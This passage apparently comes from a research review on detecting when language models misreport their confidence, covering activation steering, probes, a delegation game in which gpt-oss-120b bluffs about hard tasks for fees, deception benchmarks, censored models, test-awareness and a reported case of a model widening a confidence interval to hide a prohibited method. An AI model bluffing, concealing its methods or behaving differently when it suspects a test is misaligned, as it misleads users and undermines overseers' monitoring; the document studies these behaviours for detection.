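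Researchers could try to recover a model's honest confidence without first proving that it had misreported anything, but success would be harder to recognize than when recovering a hidden ability. A recovered ability shows up as correct answers, but a stated confidence of 60% doesn't become more credible because an intervention produced it. Miao and Ungar found that average stated confidence changed roughly in proportion to how hard they pushed the model's activations along the direction associated with it. Researchers therefore can't tell from the stated confidence alone how hard to push to get an honest report.

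Work on ordinary overconfidence judges stated confidence by how well it matches accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found that their correction worked best at a strength of about 0.5 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that stronger corrections made calibration worse. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) describes a method that changes stated confidence only when a probe classifies an answer as wrong but confident. These methods could make a model's stated confidence more useful, but they would also lower it when the model honestly reported high confidence in a wrong answer.

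The edit that Tan and colleagues used suggests a better target, which is the model's own activations under a neutral prompt. It would need one change. Setting every question to the same average could erase real differences between a 60% answer and a 95% answer. A researcher could instead remove only the average shift caused by the instruction to misreport:

h → h + (t_neutral − t_instructed) v

Here v is the direction separating the two prompts, and the two t values are the average positions along it. If an instruction to exaggerate shifts every question by about the same amount, this would remove the exaggeration and keep the differences between questions.

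In a study of how models compute stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues found one place where such an edit might work. Shifting Gemma's activations at the line break after its answer changed its confidence rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25, while shifting them at the next position had no effect. If the instruction comes after the answer, the edit would also have to come later, closer to where the model gives its rating.

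None of these studies tried to restore a confidence figure that a model had deliberately misreported. Researchers could test this by holding the answers fixed, telling the model to overstate or understate its confidence, and checking whether the edit returns each figure to the value the model gives under a neutral prompt. The restored figures should also match the bets the model accepts.

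## Confidence distorted by incentives and pressure, without an instruction to lie

People are more likely to give work to an AI agent that sounds sure of itself, and the company selling the agent earns money when they do. Training on user approval or revenue could therefore teach a model to exaggerate its confidence without anyone ordering it to. Researchers have imitated this pressure in several ways, with one study measuring confidence figures and two others examining false or misleading answers.

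### A game about getting the job

*The Confidence Game*, by Raghu Arghal, Saswati Sarkar and Shirin Saeedi Bidokhti, describes the incentive as a game between an AI agent and a user. The game has two rounds, and each round works as follows:

1. The user has a task. She can do it herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or delegate it to the agent for a fee.
2. The agent learns its chance of success, which is high if the task is easy and low if it is hard. The user can't see this figure.
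3. The agent reports either the high figure or the low one.
4. The user decides whether to delegate. If she does, the agent keeps the fee even if it fails.
5. She finds out whether the agent can do the task only if she delegates it.

The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest and always reports the true figure, or strategic and reports whatever earns it the most. She also doesn't know the agent's ability, meaning how often its tasks turn out to be easy. She revises both beliefs after the first round, so an agent that loses her trust earns nothing in the second.

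In the main experiment, a finished task is worth 1.00 to the user, doing it herself takes effort worth 0.50, and the fee for delegating it is 0.10. The agent succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. Delegating an easy task is therefore worth 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 to her on average, more than the 0.50 she gets by doing it herself. Delegating a hard one is worth only 0.05. She is better off delegating only the easy tasks, but the agent has an incentive to be given all of them.

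### Why honest reporting breaks down

If the user believed that even strategic agents report honestly, she would be wrong. She would take every high report to mean an easy task and blame any failure on bad luck, since easy tasks sometimes fail too. A strategic agent with a hard task would therefore report the high figure, because it could collect the fee and keep its reputation even if it failed.

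In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium here, because if the user trusts the reports, the agent can gain by lying without penalty. The incentive to lie is even more direct in the last round, when the agent has no future reputation to protect. At most, a strategic agent might report honestly to a user who ignores its reports, since they then don't affect what the user does. The result also assumes that the user can't penalise the agent for its failures.

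How much a strategic agent should exaggerate depends on its reputation. If the user would go on trusting it after a failure, it should always report the high figure. If a single failure would end her trust, it has to weigh the two fees. Let δ be the weight it puts on the first-round fee and 1 − δ the weight on the second. Bluffing on a hard task gains the first fee but loses the second with a probability of 0.85, so bluffing every time pays if

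δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ), which means δ > 0.46

A more patient agent bluffs on only some of its hard tasks. It can't stop altogether, because the user would then go back to excusing failures and bluffing would again carry no penalty.

Understating confidence is harder to profit from. An agent that reports the low figure for an easy task normally loses a fee. It can profit only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents report every easy task as easy, so the user will read reports this way only if they believe honest agents are a minority. Strategic agents must also report some hard tasks as easy, to make high reports a worse sign, so understatement never occurs without overstatement in this game. The game also doesn't reward appearing weak, so it leaves out the usual motive for sandbagging.

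### A model that knew its chances

The researchers gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The prompt stated only the agent's chance of success (85% or 15%), the payoffs, the user's current beliefs about the agent and the weight on each round, with no task to perform. They tried 100 combinations of beliefs and weights and collected almost 4,000 reports.

The model reported the high figure for 56.0% of hard tasks and 98.3% of easy ones. Ordinary miscalibration can't explain this, because the correct figure was in the prompt. The prompt also left out the task, so the model had nothing that could make it doubt the figure.

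There is also fairly good evidence that the payoffs caused the misreports. Before choosing a report, the model had to write down how much it expected to earn from each option in each round. When the weighted totals differed, it chose the report with the higher total 95.2% of the time. Because the model wrote both the estimates and the choice, this shows only that they were consistent. But a confused model would probably have been less consistent.

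The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. Where bluffing every time was the only equilibrium, it bluffed 71.6% of the time on average at the highest first-round weight the researchers tried. It seems to have underestimated how much the user trusted it. In cases where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance of delegation at about 68% on average.

These bluffs can make the report useless. Suppose an agent bluffs at the measured rates and only 20% of its tasks are easy. About 70% of its high reports are about hard tasks, and the chance of success after a high report is about 36%. The user needs a 60% chance of success to break even, so she should ignore the report. If 80% of the tasks are easy, that chance is about 76%, and she should delegate.

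A user who knows how often an agent bluffs can decide whether to trust its high-confidence reports in general, but can't tell which of them are bluffs. *The Confidence Game* estimates that a user who trusted the model's reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% comes from information the reports no longer contain, so she couldn't recover that part even if she knew the model's habits.

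### How much the prompt invites bluffing

The prompt didn't explicitly tell the model to lie, but it came close. It said "You are STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY", explained that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and told the model to maximise its payoff. A model that took the prompt as a game might bluff as people do in poker, which wouldn't show that it would deceive people outside the game.

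The researchers also tried other wordings with the same payoffs:

| What the prompt contained | Hard tasks reported as easy |
|---|---|
| Permission for strategic agents to misreport | 86% |
| The same, plus a statement that the user acts rationally | 83% |
| The same, plus a request to predict the user's decision | 71% |
| No such request, but a reminder about the second round and an instruction to think through both rounds | 62% |
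| The reminder, plus a request for the expected payoff from each report | 56% |

The reported 56% is therefore the lowest of the five rates. Changing the wording could move the rate by 30 percentage points even with the same incentive, so none of these figures measures a fixed tendency in the model.

Under a sixth wording, which gave the payoffs but didn't explain what a strategic agent may do, the model often treated dishonesty as reporting the opposite of the truth, so it reported the low figure for easy tasks. The researchers left this version out of their results as an artefact, but it suggests that the model was partly role-playing a dishonest agent instead of responding to the payoffs.

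A better test of the incentive would keep the fee but drop the label "strategic". Researchers could then vary the fee, or pay the agent the same amount whether or not the user delegated. If the exaggeration disappeared when it no longer earned the agent anything, that would be much stronger evidence of the incentive's effect than a high rate of bluffing under one prompt.

### The same incentive on real maths questions

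In a second experiment, gpt-oss-120b had to judge its own chances. The researchers took multiple-choice maths questions from SuperGPQA, a benchmark with an answer key, and asked each one twice. One prompt simply asked for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The other asked for the same things inside the first round of the game. These are the averages over 1,088 pairs of responses:

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
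|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |

Overconfidence doubled, but more because accuracy fell, by 0.061, than because the model exaggerated its confidence, which rose by 0.035. The researchers couldn't explain the fall in accuracy. It persisted when they shortened the game prompt, allowed longer replies and removed the instruction to reason first. The model may just have had less attention for the maths, which would make it less accurate without making it dishonest.

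The last row of the table is better evidence of a change in reporting. In the game, the model's confidence was much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. It gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 in 56% of its responses, and 94% of its figures were multiples of 0.1, compared with 10% when the model was asked plainly. When it stated 0.90 or more, it was right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% inside it.

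In the game, the model stated a confidence of at least 0.6 on 65.0% of the questions for which it had given less than 0.6 when asked plainly. Some of that increase would probably have occurred without any incentive, because confidence ratings vary between attempts, and questions selected for a low first rating will tend to get a higher second one. Asking the plain question twice would show how large this effect is.

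These figures are also hard to call misreports because the model answered each question again in the game, and its two ratings were sometimes about different answers. To measure a change in the confidence gap, researchers would have to hold the answer fixed and ask only for the rating.

*The Confidence Game* reports only what the model wrote in both experiments, not its activations. The experiment with supplied probabilities shows that a model can misreport its confidence for gain, but neither experiment tests whether a detector that reads activations could detect this. The maths experiment would be better for testing one, because a probe couldn't succeed there by copying a probability from the prompt. Researchers could compare the confidence the model reports in the game with P(True) for the same answer, measured in a new conversation that doesn't mention the game.

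### Scenarios that give a model a reason to mislead

Asad and colleagues studied misleading answers on DeceptionBench and MASK, the two of their question sets that put models under pressure. When the models had a neutral system prompt, with only an instruction to reason their way to an answer, the team's monitoring model classified 47% of Qwen3-32B's DeceptionBench replies and 57% of GLM-4.7-Flash's as deceptive. On MASK, the shares were 27% and 22%.

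They then tested whether the models' own ratings could pick out these replies. The table gives the AUROC for three signals, each scored so that a low value counts as suspicious:

| Model and question set | Reported belief | Commitment | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.884 | 0.732 | 0.710 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.864 | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.716 | 0.558 | 0.643 |
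| GLM, MASK | 0.825 | 0.649 | 0.642 |

Reported belief did best in every row, although P(True) was almost as good for Qwen on MASK. Token probability reached at most 0.74 for these two models. So, as with instructed lies, asking how likely an answer was to be true was more useful than asking how well the model could defend it. DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar pattern. On MASK, its reported belief averaged 0.21 for deceptive replies and 0.84 for the rest.

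These scores are more informative than the ones that pool honest and dishonest system prompts, since a detector can't do well here by recognising an instruction to answer falsely. But the deceptive and honest replies still come from different scenarios, so a detector could do well by rating how suspicious the scenario is, regardless of the reply. Sampling many replies to each scenario and comparing the deceptive ones with the honest ones within each scenario would remove this problem.

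The deception was also not entirely uninstructed. One DeceptionBench scenario casts the model as a salesperson with a counterfeit luxury product, and the user asks how it would describe the item "to make customers believe this item is authentic". Qwen advised stressing the item's resemblance to luxury goods without naming a brand, and it rated its commitment at 0.75 and its belief at 0.05. The system prompt hadn't asked for a falsehood, but the user had asked for a way to deceive people. The experiment therefore shows that models will help with a deception when a scenario calls for it, but not that they will start one on their own.

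The belief rating is ambiguous here, as it is for ThoughtCrime's ethical dilemmas. Qwen's rating of "almost certainly incorrect" could mean that the item wasn't authentic, that the advice was wrong to give, or that the advice wouldn't work.

GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, and its results come closest to showing misreported confidence. It rated its belief in its deceptive DeceptionBench replies at 0.78 on average, no lower than for its other replies. When it rated the same replies in a new conversation, the average fell to 0.56, while the average for its other replies barely changed. A model that overstated its belief while playing the role would produce this pattern, but so would one whose belief in the answer actually rose during the original conversation. Only 23 deceptive replies had usable ratings from both conversations, so the result does little more than justify a larger test.

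### Switching answers after a hint

Hollinsworth and colleagues gave models misleading answer keys and compared their replies to the same question. The experiment concerns false answers, and the models don't state a confidence figure. The key contradicted an answer that the model had given in all ten neutral trials. The researchers sampled up to 16 replies to each prompt with a key, and looked for questions on which the model sometimes switched and sometimes kept its original answer. They then deleted the reasoning, asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the key, and compared the probe's score when "Yes" was filled in as the reply with its score when "No" was, as they did for hidden goals.

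The test covered models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi families, with 197 to 601 questions per model. The axial probe, the small transformer that also did well on hidden goals, separated switched answers from unswitched ones almost perfectly on Qwen3.5-9B and larger Qwen models. It did worst on the two models that use the fewest parameters per token. Simple probes that read one layer at a time did worse than the axial probe.

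As with hidden goals, a probe was often unnecessary. The self-report score was also close to perfect on the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters. The probe clearly outperformed self-report on Qwen3.5-2B and two of the Nemotron models. These models apparently contained information about the switch that they didn't reliably use when asked about it, which is when a probe would be most useful.

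The hint invites dishonesty less than the other setups do, because the prompt doesn't assign the model a dishonest role, ask it to mislead a third party, or offer it a fee. Still, the researchers kept only replies that didn't mention the key, so the experiment can't show how often a model would hide its use of one. The researchers also wrote both possible replies for the model, including the one claiming it would have given the same answer anyway.

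A more serious concern is that the hint may reveal which answers the model switched. If the hint always names a letter other than the model's original choice, the final answer matches the hint exactly when the model has switched. A detector could then score perfectly by comparing the two letters, without any access to what the model believes. Deleting the reasoning doesn't prevent this. Researchers could check for it by adding cases in which the hint names the model's original answer. The answer and the hint would then match even though the model hadn't switched, and a good detector should not flag those cases.

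Even a detector that passed this check would show only that the hint had changed the answer. The hint may have persuaded the model, which doesn't matter for the yes-or-no question but does matter for judging whether a confidence figure is honest. If a model switches from B to C and reports 95% confidence in C, the figure is honest if the hint convinced the model and a misreport if the model chose C only to match the hint.

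Researchers could separate these cases by varying how reliable the key is. They might tell the model that the key has been right on only half of past questions, ask how likely C is to be correct, and offer it bets on B and C. If it said it was 95% sure of C but preferred to bet on B, a change of mind would not easily explain its stated confidence.

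## Whether the results carry over to spontaneous misreporting

Spontaneous misreporting is misreporting that no experimenter instructed or trained a model to produce. It is what people most want to catch, but researchers have no large labelled collection of it on which to test a detector. When Hollinsworth and colleagues needed dishonest replies that models had written themselves, they had to use deception games, pressure, instructions to lie and disreputable personas, because models rarely deceive without such prompting. Anyone who expects results from these settings to hold for spontaneous misreporting is relying on an argument with four premises:

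1. The test model has its own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct.
2. The confidence it states departs from that estimate.
3. The readout tracks the estimate, and not the instruction or training that caused the misreport.
4. A model that misreports spontaneously uses the same internal signals as the test model.

If all four claims hold, a readout that works on the test model should also work on a model that misreports spontaneously. Experiments on test models can support every claim except the one about shared signals, which requires comparing them with a spontaneous misreporter, and nobody has identified one yet. That model must also have an estimate and report a confidence that differs from it, because otherwise the readout has nothing to detect.

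### Whether the model knows its own confidence

Kumaran and colleagues studied how models compute stated confidence and found that the model stored an estimate before anything in its input indicated that it would be asked for a rating. This suggests that models also form estimates in ordinary use, when nobody asks for one.

These estimates may be too incoherent to treat as a single number. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured models' confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. Only one option can be right, so the four values should add up to 100%. The average totals were about 198 to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and 135 to 243% when they appeared as the user's. The inflation also affected P(True), which is based on the probability a model assigns to the word "True" rather than on a confidence level it writes out.

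The best reply is that a test for misreporting needs an estimate for one fixed answer that stays stable when only the reason to misreport changes, but it doesn't need a coherent scale. Totals of 200% are a good reason not to treat a readout of 0.60 as the model's exact degree of belief, but the model may still have an estimate.

The estimate doesn't have to be accurate either, because an honest report should match it even when it is poor. Kumaran and colleagues studied when models decline to answer and found that Gemma 3 27B's activations just before the answer barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59. Any further information about correctness in those activations didn't help predict which questions the model declined. The model seems to have acted on its confidence without any hidden knowledge of which answers were right.

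### Overconfidence with no hidden doubt

Training that rewards confident-sounding answers could raise a model's internal confidence along with the confidence it states. Even a perfect readout of internal confidence would then show no gap between the two.

A model's stated confidence can also fail to reflect its internal uncertainty. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* interprets the near-maximum figures from small models as a failure to report an internal signal that still separates right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues found components that raise stated confidence in models nobody told to exaggerate, which is consistent with that explanation.

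These invented figures show how a detector that looks for a gap would treat each case:

| Case | Stated | Internal | Detector | Deliberate misreport? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model hides its doubt | 0.95 | 0.60 | Flags it | Yes |
| The doubt doesn't reach the stated figure | 0.95 | 0.60 | Flags it | No |
| The model is sincerely overconfident | 0.95 | 0.95 | Passes it | No |

It can be hard to tell which case applies. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested an uninstructed model in scenarios where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it gave a number. In the numeric format, most of the token probability was on "5", the rating for certainty, so a readout based on those probabilities would have shown little doubt. Because the model usually expressed uncertainty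 when it could use words, its numeric ratings seem to reflect a problem with the format more than a sincere belief that it was certain.

Varying the model's reason to misreport can help distinguish doubt it deliberately hides from doubt that doesn't affect its stated confidence. Sincere overconfidence has to be addressed differently, by checking the model's stated confidence against an answer key.

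### Which persona's belief the readout finds

The Bird Labs model makes it harder to say what counts as the model's own estimate, because it pursues its hidden goal only with enterprise customers but denies having that goal to both enterprise and free customers.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' axial probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on the denials to enterprise customers and 0.75 on the denials to free customers. It flagged only 2% of the latter, no more than its false-positive rate on honest answers.

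Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-customer prompt activates a persona that doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, the denial is honest in that context, and the probe is correct not to flag it. An AUROC of 0.75 is still above chance, so the activations differed somewhat between denials of this goal and denials of others. That difference might come from a trace of the hidden goal or from the subject of the questions.

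The same thing could happen with confidence. A model acting as a sales assistant might state 90% confidence that a laptop battery lasts ten hours. A readout in that conversation might also give 90%, while P(True) in a new conversation gives 60%. Both readouts could be working correctly if the model's estimate depends on its role. Whether the stated 90% is a misreport then depends on which estimate we count as the model's own.

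This is less of a problem for someone monitoring a live conversation than for an auditor examining a model before release. A persona that deliberately exaggerates must have the lower estimate available while it does so, and a readout taken in that conversation could find it. In a pre-release audit, the persona that would misreport may never become active, a limit that Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge. An auditor can try many prompts but cannot know whether any of them would activate that persona.

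### How researchers made and selected the test cases

Cooney and colleagues trained seven of the eight organisms in the hidden-goal tests by prompt distillation, so a detector might depend on an internal trace of following an instruction. A model that gradually learned to exaggerate because users rewarded it would never have had such an instruction. Trained lies were also harder to detect than prompted ones, which suggests caution, although part of that difference came from the subject of the lies.

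The lies studied also differ from spontaneous misreporting because the researchers kept only those that the model's reasoning revealed. This excludes models that conceal a belief without writing about it.

Written admissions may also become less common. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

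Results from Hollinsworth and colleagues partly answer this objection. Only 5.5% of their training transcripts contained any reasoning, and their probes still detected many lies after they deleted the reasoning from the test cases, so the probes don't depend on an admission in the text. But deleting the reasoning doesn't change how the test cases were selected. The lies still come from occasions when the model had explicitly reasoned about what it was hiding, and such reasoning might leave a stronger trace in the activations than a habit of exaggeration would.

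### Whether different lies share a signal

If lying had one internal signature, a detector trained on some kinds of lie should work on others. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. In some settings the models denied abilities they had, and in others they agreed with a user's mistake, invented a reason for an answer or protected an employer's reputation.

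To identify lies, the researchers first asked a question neutrally, then asked it again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, they treated the second as a possible lie and had GPT-5 check it. This check changed about a quarter of the labels. GPT-5 had agreed with a human annotator on 60 to 100% of examples, depending on the kind of lie, but the annotator had labelled at most ten examples of each kind.

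They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types to answer whether they had lied. These detectors did very well on new examples of those types but much worse on the other half, where their AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.75 was barely better than asking a model without the extra training. Neither further training nor combining more kinds of lie closed the gap.

Detectors worked in new settings mainly when these resembled their training examples. A detector trained on models denying an ability also caught deliberately poor chess moves, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie could barely detect sandbagging.

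Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Some labelled lies may be reflexes, and some prompts may change what the model believes, as Smith and colleagues had warned. A model may also have no access to the reason for its answer. In one setting, examples in the prompt taught models that a starred option was correct. The models then chose a wrong starred option and justified it with facts about the subject. If the process that wrote the justification had no information about the star's influence, the model was inventing a plausible reason, not concealing the real one. A model could misstate its confidence in the same way, giving a plausible figure because it has no access to the signal that a probe reads.

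This is good evidence against assuming that all lies share a signal, but it counts more against lie detectors than against confidence readouts. A lie detector has to recognise new kinds of lies, while P(True) needs only the model's estimate for the answer in question, whatever the model's reason for misreporting it.

Larger models also did much better without fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers asked it whether a transcript contained a lie. Asking about "the AI" generally worked better than asking the model about itself. Some prompt formats included the system prompt that had applied the pressure, so the models may have succeeded partly by recognising the situation.

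The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained transferred much further. The team tested the probes on agents using software tools, some of which were told to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. The best AUROC on one set of tests, SHADE-Arena, was 0.987. Performance kept improving as they increased the training data to about 153,000 transcripts. Hopkins and colleagues had used about 5,000 examples at a time, with smaller models and detectors that gave a one-word answer instead of reading activations directly.

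Broader data and larger models probably explain some of the difference, since every probe did much worse on the smallest model of each family. The result makes shared signals more plausible. But an instruction caused the agents' misbehaviour, so the result still shows transfer from one kind of staged dishonesty to another.

### Models censored by their developers

Some released models make false statements that no experimenter trained them to make. Companies in China train their models to censor politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. This behaviour isn't fully spontaneous, because developers trained it, but they didn't do so to test lie detectors.

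Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied two such models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They generated 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept the 100 on which Qwen3-32B's answers were least accurate. They used 10 to develop their methods and the other 90 for testing. The models answered some of these questions correctly on some attempts, which suggests that they had the relevant knowledge.

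To label the answers, the researchers collected more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and checked them with Gemini 3 Flash. They then used Gemini to rate each answer's accuracy and identify the facts it mentioned or contradicted. A truthful answer had to score above 50 out of 100, mention more than half of the facts and contradict none. An answer could count as untruthful only if it scored 50 or less and mentioned at most half of the facts, so the label partly measures omission. The researchers excluded answers on which these measures disagreed.

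The simplest detection method was to show a censored model its own answer as though another model had written it, and ask whether the answer was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking GPT-4.1-mini, even though GPT-4.1-mini should have had an advantage because it had also supplied the reference facts.

Asking for a confession in the original conversation was less reliable. It worked on Qwen3-32B but raised more false alarms. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

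The researchers also trained linear probes on 306 pairs of examples. Each pair contained the same statement twice, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the probes did about as well as the model's classification of its own answers. They did worse on Qwen3-32B, but they needed less compute because the model didn't have to write a judgement. This is some of the most direct support for the transfer argument, because the probes learned from instructed falsehood, using statements unrelated to censorship, and still picked out false answers that no prompt had requested.

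Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same 90 questions to test their own probes on six models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood. The researchers kept answers rated above 90 as deceptive and those below 10 as truthful, and continued sampling until they had at least 100 of each. All four probe designs reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

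These results concern factual falsehoods, as labelled by other models. Neither team asked the censored models for a confidence figure. Excluding answers rated in the middle of the scale also removed half-truths, which are likely to be harder to classify. If the false answers came mostly from different questions than the truthful ones, a probe could have learned to distinguish the questions' subjects. It might also have recognised the style of official statements, which researchers could check by testing it on true statements written in the same style.

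A censored model might sincerely accept the official account while answering. Its later judgement that the answer is inaccurate counts against this, but that judgement could also reflect a different persona, like the one that answered free customers in the Bird Labs experiment. To test the model's confidence, researchers could ask it how likely a censored claim is to be true, once after it has made the claim itself and once when another model appears to have made it. They would need to make the same comparison for uncontroversial claims, because models are more confident in their own answers anyway.

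### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is in an experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic therefore considers their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

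A model that detects signs of a test might report its confidence honestly there and exaggerate elsewhere, which would make misreporting look rarer than it is. A model told to exaggerate might also treat the task as role-play. A probe trained on its activations could then learn to detect role-play, and would miss exaggeration that occurs without it.

Written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to these suspicions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examines these suspicions with a tool that translates activations into text. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and another reconstructs the activation from the description. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

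They used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where it apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the tool detected such awareness more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the rate at which the model mentioned it was near zero in most of them.

The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated their findings with other methods. If the descriptions are good enough, researchers could answer part of the objection by using them to separate cases with and without signs of suspicion, then measuring the confidence gap in each group. A gap that looked the same in both groups would be better evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

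### Evidence from production models

The closest known case of spontaneously misreported confidence involves early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. According to the newsletter writer kenhuangus, the model accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method during internal testing, then tried to disguise how accurate its answer was by widening its confidence interval, the range within which it claimed the true value probably lay. In *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, akulakov quotes the model as aiming for an interval that was "tight but not implausibly tight". Part of the model's system card, Anthropic's published safety report, analyses the model's internals.

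Nobody had asked the model to understate its confidence, and the answer it had found gave it good reason to be more confident than it reported. Anthropic's analysis of this and similar incidents found activity in features (activation patterns that researchers have linked to concepts) associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion. The case therefore supports the idea that internal signals can accompany a spontaneous misreport.

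But these features indicate concealment and don't measure the model's confidence, so they provide no figure to compare with the interval. The model may also have been concealing the prohibited method more than its confidence. Although akulakov describes the written reasoning in these incidents as clean, the quoted phrase suggests that a careful reader could have caught this one. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the card, reports other cases in which signals of concealment were active but the written reasoning gave no indication of it.

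Attempts to cover up rule violations were also very rare, making up less than 0.001% of interactions, or fewer than one in 100,000, by kenhuangus's account. At that rate, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real case, even if it never missed one.

A limited search found no 2026 system card or interpretability report that systematically compares a production model's stated confidence with an internal estimate for the same answers. Developers do report calibration problems found by other means. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the Mythos 5.2 card, which calls the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" after an exercise with expert teams. The model tended to overestimate the originality of small changes to existing work. That finding comes from comparing the model's judgements with those of experts, so it can't show whether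 the model had doubts it didn't express.

Developers already use activation probes to monitor production models, but mostly for other purposes. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* describes systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind that look for misuse by people, not misaligned behaviour by the model itself. A probe that needs little compute screens the traffic, and a language model examines the suspicious cases.

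OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for catching misaligned behaviour inside the company. Activation probes form the first layer, followed by a model that reviews cases, then automated investigations, and finally a human response. A first-layer probe can be useful even if it raises many false alarms, because later layers can dismiss them. Anthropic also runs monitors that work by translating activations into text, but Lindsey does not think they are reliable enough yet to be a primary defence.
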